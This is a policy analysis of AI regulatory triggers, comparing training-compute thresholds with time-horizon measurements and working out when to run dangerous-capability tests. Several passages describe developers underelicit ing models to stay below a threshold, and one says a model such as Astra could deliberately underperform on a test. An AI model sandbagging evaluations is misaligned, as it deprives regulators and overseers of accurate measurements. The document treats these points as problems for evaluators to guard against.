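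Deciding how much computation to add is difficult. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer may generate 100 answers and keep only the best, and that the same answers may later be used to train several other models. They favour counting the computation that directly changes the deployed model's parameters, with some exceptions. This keeps the calculation manageable but leaves out much of the computation that makes a distilled model good.

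Developers and users can also improve a model's results by using more compute when they run it, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and selecting one. Erben and colleagues exclude this compute from the training total because it is often used after a model's release, though they would count it when a developer uses such methods during training. The exclusion makes sense for deciding a developer's duties, but it means that two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them.

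Specialised models can be dangerous even when trained with very little compute. In the ReproBAIT experiments on biological design tools, agents rebuilt ProteinMPNN in 12 hours with one graphics processor. Even if the processor ran at 10¹⁵ operations per second throughout, training would have used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the EU threshold. Neither that threshold nor one based on time horizon would cover such a tool.

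### Hooker's criticism and the defence of compute as a first filter

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, an AI researcher, argued that the relationship between compute and ability is increasingly unpredictable, since smaller models often outperform larger ones. She also argued that there was no clear scientific reason to set the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and that a fixed number would soon be out of date. In her view, regulators who looked only at training compute would miss improvements in data quality and optimisation, which often account for differences in ability.

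Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend a narrower use of compute, as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. They consider it the most suitable metric for this purpose because it correlates with ability, it is available early and outsiders can check it. What a developer must do about a particular model should then depend on other evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position, describing compute as further removed from risk than model capabilities are and warning against using it directly for high-stakes decisions.

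Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger. If a law uses compute as a filter, the serious problem is that a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, which is more likely when smaller models can outperform larger ones.

Erben, Heim and colleagues answered each of Hooker's points in 2025. They argue that small models with unusual abilities do not require a lower threshold, because the Commission can designate them individually. They also suggest making the threshold relative, for example by keeping it at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This gives the threshold the clear purpose of identifying the leading models.

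The first answer depends on the Commission learning of a small model's abilities in time. Nobody is automatically required to run systemic-risk tests on a model below the threshold, so the evidence would often have to come from outsiders. An independent evaluator could measure a small open model's time horizon and alert the Commission if it was close to those of models whose providers already have the stricter duties.

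The case for compute has become somewhat weaker since 2024. Erben and colleagues themselves report that compute has become less correlated with ability as developers rely more on later training and on computation at run time. DeepSeek, for example, used roughly 20% of the training compute for its R1 model to improve its reasoning after the main training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) acknowledges that critics have a reasonable case, and says laws still rely on compute mainly because it is easy to use. A company knows how much compute it will use before it trains a model, which makes the number valuable to a regulator even if it predicts the model's ability only roughly.

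### One model has several time horizons

A time horizon has a similar problem with computation at run time, because it depends on how many tokens evaluators let the agent use. When Lyptus Research raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber horizon became 3.4 times as long, reaching 10.5 hours. Another fivefold increase with the same effect would extend it to about 36 hours at 50 million tokens. AISI found a weaker relationship in its own tests, where 20 times as many tokens made the best 80% horizon about seven times as long. At that rate, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon would be about 30 hours at 50 million tokens.

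The model would be below a 16-hour threshold in both of Lyptus's tests and well above it in the hypothetical third, even though the model and its training compute are the same in all three.

Evaluators could publish the horizon at several token budgets, so that a regulator can see how it changes with budget. They could also report how many tokens a model needs to reach a particular horizon. At the two rates above, GPT-5.3 Codex would need about 17 to 19 million tokens per task to reach 16 hours. A regulator could compare the cost of those tokens with attackers' budgets. That cost would fall as models improved or tokens became cheaper, and either change would make an attack easier.

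A developer that wants a low result can also underelicit its model, which means testing it in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. Cutting the token budget to a fifth would have lowered GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon by about 70%. Customers can still use the model with a larger budget and better tools, whereas a developer that uses less training compute to avoid a threshold usually gets a weaker model. A horizon threshold is therefore easier to evade than a compute threshold, unless the regulator runs the test or chooses its conditions.

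A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, as Astra could, but it cannot change how much compute its developer used to train it. An evaluator who suspects underperformance could therefore use training compute as a check. If a model was trained with far more compute than its predecessor but has a shorter horizon, the evaluator should find out why before accepting the result.

### Giving a private test legal force

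METR warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable systems. It may skip a release or publish a result long after starting the measurement. That is reasonable for a research group, but if a law relied on METR's published results, a developer's duties could depend on whether METR had found time to test the developer's model.

METR would also gain unsought power over companies, since its choices of tasks, scaffold and scoring could affect whether a model crosses a threshold. A company facing a fine would want to inspect the tasks, but the suite is useful partly because developers have not seen most of them. A court or an independent expert could examine the tasks confidentially, and evaluators could publish old tasks after replacing them.

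A public body could run its own suite instead. AISI already tests models for the British government, and the EU's AI Office could use the Commission's new powers to evaluate models. A public suite would make it clearer who is responsible for the result, but long tasks and human completion times would pose the same difficulties.

Legal procedures are also slow compared with the growth of horizons. If the Commission changed a threshold through a delegated act (a rule it makes under powers the main law gives it), the European Parliament and the Council would have three months to object. The act could take effect sooner only if both agreed. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by almost 80% in three months. The law should therefore state the test's purpose and the procedure for changing the test, and leave the task list and the number of hours to a body that can update them quickly.

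### Triggers based on the company

A regulator could also choose which companies to supervise, for example by revenue, and apply the rules to all of their advanced models. Accountants already check revenue, and a company cannot easily hide $500 million of it. A company-based trigger also reduces the problem of distillation, because it would cover a large developer's small models. It could also cover models that the company uses only internally, which matter for autonomy risk.

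California and New York apply their revenue test only to companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the test narrows the compute trigger rather than replacing it. A new company with rich investors could train a very capable model before it had enough revenue to meet the test. California's rule may cover some of these companies because it counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which Steptoe notes could include major investors. A company that uses little computing power to distil a competitor's model could still escape both tests.

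A threshold based on training cost would avoid the problem of the rich start-up. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at roughly $7 million. But developers could argue about whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year, so after three years $7 million would buy almost 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations (1.35³ = 2.46). Revenue and cost help a regulator find organisations that can afford to comply, but both are poor indicators of what a particular model can do.

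### Definitions based on ability

Lawmakers could define the systems they are worried about instead of using compute or revenue as triggers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law, and Reason magazine argued in November that it would criminalise today's AI. Such a definition is closer to lawmakers' concern, but someone still has to test for each trait. A long time horizon could be evidence that an agent can work autonomously, but it would not show that the agent is superintelligent.

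The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is also based on ability, with compute as a proxy. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes testing for these capabilities directly, using a statistical method that finds what results from varied benchmarks have in common and combines them into a simpler measure of ability. Such a measure could cover more fields than METR's suite and would be harder for a developer to manipulate than a single test. But its units would have no everyday meaning, whereas a time horizon in hours gives at least some idea of what kind of work a model can do.

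The EU definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model could stop meeting it while remaining just as dangerous as before. A regulator concerned with a particular harm would also need a fixed standard.

### Using compute first and horizon second

The most practical combination is to use training compute to determine who must measure a model's time horizon, and then use the result to determine what happens next. This keeps the amount of testing manageable. Suppose 60 models exceed 10²⁵ operations and 15 of them exceed 10²⁶. At two weeks per model, testing all 60 one after another would take 120 weeks, while testing only the 15 would take 30. The regulator would learn about each large model before training and could have its test ready by the time the model was finished.

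The disadvantage of requiring a model to exceed both the time-horizon and training-compute thresholds is that a dangerous model below either one is not subject to the stronger rules. If each trigger catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly catches 30% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both catches 81% of dangerous models and wrongly catches 9% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
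|---|---|---|
| Either trigger alone | 90% | 30% |
| Both triggers required | 81% | 9% |
| One of the two is enough | 99% | 51% |

Requiring both triggers makes sense for a measure such as restricting a release, where a false alarm does real damage. If the only consequence is more testing, either trigger should be enough. But this would require measuring time horizons for at least a sample of models below the compute threshold. The two triggers' errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a specialised biology tool can escape both.

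The EU could try such a combination without changing the Act. It could keep the compute presumption, ask for horizon results in the evaluations developers already have to do, and use a long horizon as one reason to designate a smaller model. A developer might submit a short horizon as evidence against the presumption. The Commission should be much more sceptical of a short horizon than a long one, because bad testing can easily make a horizon too short, while only cheating or a faulty task makes one much too long. It could accept a long reported horizon immediately but repeat the test, with its own scaffold and a generous token budget, before relieving a developer of any duties.

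## Using time horizon to decide when to run dangerous-capability tests

When time horizon is the screening trigger, evaluators first measure every model's horizon, then run domain-specific tests only on models that exceed a set threshold.

Developers already work roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the new model isn't clearly weaker, the developer may test it for skills that experts consider bottlenecks to a serious attack. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of an attack, for example by having novices attempt the steps with and without the model.

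The benchmark comparison takes days, and the bottleneck tests take a few days to a couple of weeks. A horizon measurement takes one to two weeks or more, so it is not an especially quick first stage. It saves time only if it lets evaluators skip several sets of domain tests or a long trial with human participants.

A false alarm is a harmless model above the time-horizon threshold, and a miss is a dangerous model below it. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous. A low threshold produces 35 false alarms and no misses, while a high threshold produces 5 false alarms and one miss. With the low threshold, 40 models need further testing, compared with 9 for the high one, so catching one more dangerous model takes 31 more rounds of testing. The extra testing is worthwhile if that model could help someone kill thousands of people. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar reason for sending too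 many models on to further testing.

With the low line, seven out of eight flagged models are harmless, so crossing it could not justify restricting a model's release. Domain tests can clear the harmless models, but they cannot detect dangerous models below the line, because nobody runs the tests on those models. If the screen flags 95% of dangerous models and the domain tests detect 90% of those, the two stages together detect about 86%.

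### Existing designs for screening and retesting

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. Such a developer needs only cheap tests while its models meet three conditions:

- They score below a General Capability Threshold, a set of limits on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR suggests limits below the best scores of early 2024.
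- They score below Pre-Hazard Thresholds on quick tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. These limits are well below the scores of human experts.
- The developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

A single score above a limit is enough to require full testing. A time horizon could be one of the general limits, but METR evidently did not think general limits were enough without the other two conditions. The template is a nonbinding example draft that leaves the scores blank.

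After the first full test, the template requires another full test at least every six months, and for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested in full. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more operations. Because each model is compared with the last one tested in full, a series of small improvements eventually triggers a new test.

Anthropic used the same two figures in version 2.2 of its policy, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026. In its example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months (12 × ln 4/ln 9) and the six-month limit usually comes first. If progress were twice as fast, a fourfold rise would take 3.8 months. Six months is a long interval because, at the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons more than triple in that time.

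The same version's checkpoint, based on software tasks that take two to eight hours, is the closest a company policy has come to a time-horizon trigger. If a model could not do a wide range of these tasks, Anthropic considered it too weak to have reached either of its thresholds for automated research. Once a model could do them, the company would begin testing for the thresholds themselves and aim to have stronger security nearly in place.

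Those later tests were inconclusive, which limits the usefulness of the trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic's experience also shows that frequent testing has drawbacks. It originally tested every three months, and finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their methods for bringing out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The original policy also mentioned a safety buffer of six times the effective compute. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques.

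Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also combined retesting with a margin. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, using early-warning tests that would raise an alert before a model reached a dangerous level. It has since revised the framework.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current. Under that version, it publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number. A published time horizon would give outsiders one way to check Anthropic's judgement about whether a new model is significantly more capable, at least on software tasks.

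Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code allows less testing of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The Forum says a company can make this comparison by showing either that the new model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or that it is similar to one that safeguards made safe and that it will have the same safeguards. The second comparison doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

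*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing companies' capability thresholds with "precursory capabilities", which are skills a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. Experts would divide each dangerous ability into a chain of these skills, and developers would add protections as their models acquired the later ones. If a skill is necessary for a harm, a perfect test for that skill would catch every model capable of the harm.

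An agent comes close to needing a long time horizon to run a research programme alone, but it clearly doesn't need one to answer a virologist's questions. Even for long projects, a short horizon makes success less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an agent sometimes finishes tasks much longer than its horizon.

Pistillo proposes that standards bodies agree on a shared list of precursory capabilities. Critics could object that nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to write one, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. Horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Pistillo suggests starting with the parts experts already agree on, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum.

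### Where to set the trigger

A trigger has to be low enough to leave time for testing and safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. It also has to allow for a measured horizon that is too short. Both requirements fit in one formula:

trigger = D/(E × 2^(L/T))

D is the horizon at which models become dangerous, E is the factor by which the measured horizon may be too short, L is the time needed for testing and safeguards, and T is the doubling time.

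Suppose that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. This figure is invented, as no study has established such a level. If testing and safeguards take five months and horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 2.6 in that time. If the measured horizon may also be only half the true one, testing should start when the measured horizon reaches about 7.6 hours (40/(2 × 2.62)). The table shows how this trigger changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

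| Assumption changed | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 hours |
| Danger begins at 20 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Danger begins at 160 hours | 31 hours |
| Testing and safeguards take 2 months | 13.6 hours |
| Testing and safeguards take 12 months | 2 hours |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 12.2 hours |
| Horizons double every 89 days | 6.1 hours |
| The measured horizon is exact | 15.3 hours |
| The measured horizon may be 5.5 times too short | 2.8 hours |

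The danger level matters most because it is the least certain and the trigger is proportional to it. Forecasts of automated AI research are compatible with a danger level anywhere from two working months to many human careers.

A factor of two is also a fairly optimistic allowance for error. After METR added long tasks to its suite in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the estimate, and using that factor would put the trigger at 6.6 hours. The factor of 5.5 in the table is for Opus 4.6.

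A doubling time of 3.6 months matches the tenfold annual growth in the title of *METR time horizons now 10x year*. That post predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. A regulator who relied on a slowdown could easily test too late. In early 2026, Cotra noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that forecasts made a month earlier already looked much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached about 40 hours by September.

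Safeguards can take longer than five months. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, ahead of its target date but after about seven and a half months. With that lead time, the trigger would be 4.7 hours.

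The calculation also assumes that evaluators notice immediately when a model crosses the trigger. If they measure horizons only every three months, they could be three months late, so the lead time becomes eight months and the trigger falls to 4.3 hours. With six months between measurements, it falls to 2.4 hours.

The 7.6-hour trigger gives mixed results when applied to past models. Opus 4.6 crossed it in February 2026, with a horizon of about twelve hours. Five months of preparation starting then would have ended in July, about two months before Astra reportedly reached a horizon of a working week. But if each developer had acted only on its own models, OpenAI would not have started until late June, when GPT-5.6 Sol became its first model with a published horizon above 7.6 hours under METR's normal scoring. Its preparation would then have ended in late November, almost three months after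 it released Astra. A trigger would therefore work better if all the leading developers started preparing when any one developer's model crossed it.

A developer that runs out of time can still delay a model's release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep pace. Such a pause limits misuse by customers, but it doesn't protect against the model acting on its own inside the company or being stolen. For these risks, the tests and safeguards have to be ready before the developer uses the model internally.

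### Dividing effort between near and severe dangers

Evaluators also have to decide which tests to prepare. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how to divide a limited budget between tests just beyond current abilities and tests for more severe dangers. They put danger on a single scale and gave each part of the scale a test sensitivity, k. If k is constant, the probability that the tests fail to detect a model that has passed the danger threshold is

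e^(−kx)

where x is how far the model is beyond the threshold.

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With k = 0.5 throughout, the tests have an 8% chance of missing the crossing even when a model reaches 10 (e^(−2.5)). If evaluators lack the money to develop good tests above level 6, and k falls to 0.1 there, the chance of a miss rises to about 41% (e^(−0.9)). If the threshold is also well above level 6, the chance is more than 80%.

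Evaluators who prepare only the tests for severe dangers learn little about current models and may see no sign of rising danger until a model suddenly passes one of those tests. They may also cut their budget because everything looks safe. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend a balance between the two kinds of test. They also warn that an evaluator who starts late has to spend more in a shorter time, while knowing less about how quickly the danger is growing.

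Time-horizon measurements could cover some of the testing near the frontier, since the same suite tracks gradual progress in many models. Evaluators could then devote more resources to tests for severe dangers, such as attacks on defended networks. But these results depend on the assumptions that danger lies on a single scale and that tests never raise a false alarm. Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

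### Dangerous models that the screen would miss

Some developers exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of compute from full assessment, unless the models have specialised abilities, as those trained mainly on biological sequences do. A time-horizon screen would need the same exception, since a biological design tool has no meaningful time horizon.

People can change an open model after its developer has tested it. Suppose a developer measures a five-hour horizon and publishes the model, and someone then fine-tunes it on virology or hacking. The official result is still five hours, but it no longer describes the model people are using. Under METR's template, testers try to anticipate this by doing what an attacker with the full model might do, including fine-tuning it for harmful tasks and running several copies as a team. But testers can't try every possible set of training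 data, so an open model needs dangerous-capability tests at a shorter horizon than a model its developer can withdraw.

Better scaffolds and larger token budgets can also lengthen a model's horizon after release. In the Lyptus tests, GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber horizon was below 7.6 hours with a smaller token budget and above it with a larger one, so a larger budget alone could take a model past a 7.6-hour trigger. The Forum suggests treating test results as valid for a limited time. A regulator could also order a new measurement when a much better scaffold appears, even without a new model.

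A model may also reach a dangerous level in biology or hacking before its time horizon on software tasks is unusually long. METR's Pre-Hazard Thresholds address this with a few quick tests in each dangerous field, run alongside the general ones. Some abilities may still need separate attention. The Forum gives the example of a new type of input or output that could help with laboratory work, which may warrant thorough testing even if the model scores below the leading models on general benchmarks.

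### When every leading model passes

By late 2026, a 7.6-hour trigger could no longer help a regulator choose which of the strongest models to test. Evaluators would have to run domain tests on all of them, and measuring the horizon first would only delay those tests by a week or two. Raising the trigger to 100 hours would make it selective again but would exempt models that the original calculation had treated as dangerous.

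The screen remains useful for developers further behind. Suppose a company's best model has a two-hour horizon. If its models' horizons double every 3.6 months, the company has about seven months before it crosses 7.6 hours, which is enough time to hire biologists and security experts or arrange for outside testing. The rule most helps small companies that would otherwise have to pay for full tests of every model.

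Time horizon could also help a regulator with a small staff keep track of open models. There may be dozens to watch, and they are hard to recall once people can download them. The regulator could measure the time horizon of each new open model and spend its biological and cyber testing budget on those above the threshold, plus any specialised models below it.

For the leading developers, the horizon could still help decide when to *repeat* expensive tests. A developer might redo its human trials when the horizon has doubled since the last full round or after six months, whichever comes first. At the recent pace, the horizon would double first, after 3.6 months. Full testing of a minor update could wait if the update had almost the same horizon and the same scores on quick domain tests. Using the horizon this way only works while the models are below the suite ceiling.

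Any fixed trigger is useful for only a limited time. If the weakest developer that matters is 18 months behind the strongest, a trigger that the strongest has just reached will distinguish between them for about 18 months, and after that it will apply to every developer that matters.

### Predicting the horizon from other benchmarks

A quicker method is to estimate a model's horizon from benchmarks its developer has already run. An analyst first combines the scores into a single measure of ability, adjusting for differences in benchmark difficulty, as Epoch AI does for its Capabilities Index. The analyst then fits a line relating ability to the logarithm of the horizon for models whose horizons METR has measured, and uses it to estimate the new model's horizon.

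These predictions can fit past models very well and still be unstable for new ones. One estimate from February 2026, based on eight models that METR had already measured, gave Opus 4.6 a much longer time horizon than GPT-5.3-Codex, largely because Opus 4.6 scored very high on a single reasoning benchmark. When Google published many scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro later that month, the benchmark looked easier, and the revised estimate put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead. METR's own figures were about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the new data made the prediction worse.

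Developers also choose which scores to publish, and the two companies had reported only one of the relevant benchmarks in common. A regulator could avoid this by requiring all developers to report the same benchmarks. But even complete scores would not reveal whether a model is better or worse at long tasks than its general ability suggests, and detecting such differences is one of the main reasons to measure time horizon directly.

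Predicting the horizon instead of measuring it saves time, but the added error can outweigh that benefit. Suppose the five months in the earlier calculation include two weeks for measuring the horizon. Skipping the measurement would raise the trigger from 7.6 to 8.4 hours. But if the predicted horizon could be half the measured value, the total error could reach a factor of four, and the trigger would have to fall to 4.2 hours. A larger number of harmless models would then need domain tests.

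Predictions are more useful where a full measurement is impractical. A developer can run short benchmarks on a partly trained model and get a rough warning before training ends, and a regulator can check dozens of small models in the time METR needs to measure one. In these cases, it may be simpler to set the trigger as a score on the combined index. Converting the score into hours makes it easier to understand but adds another source of error.
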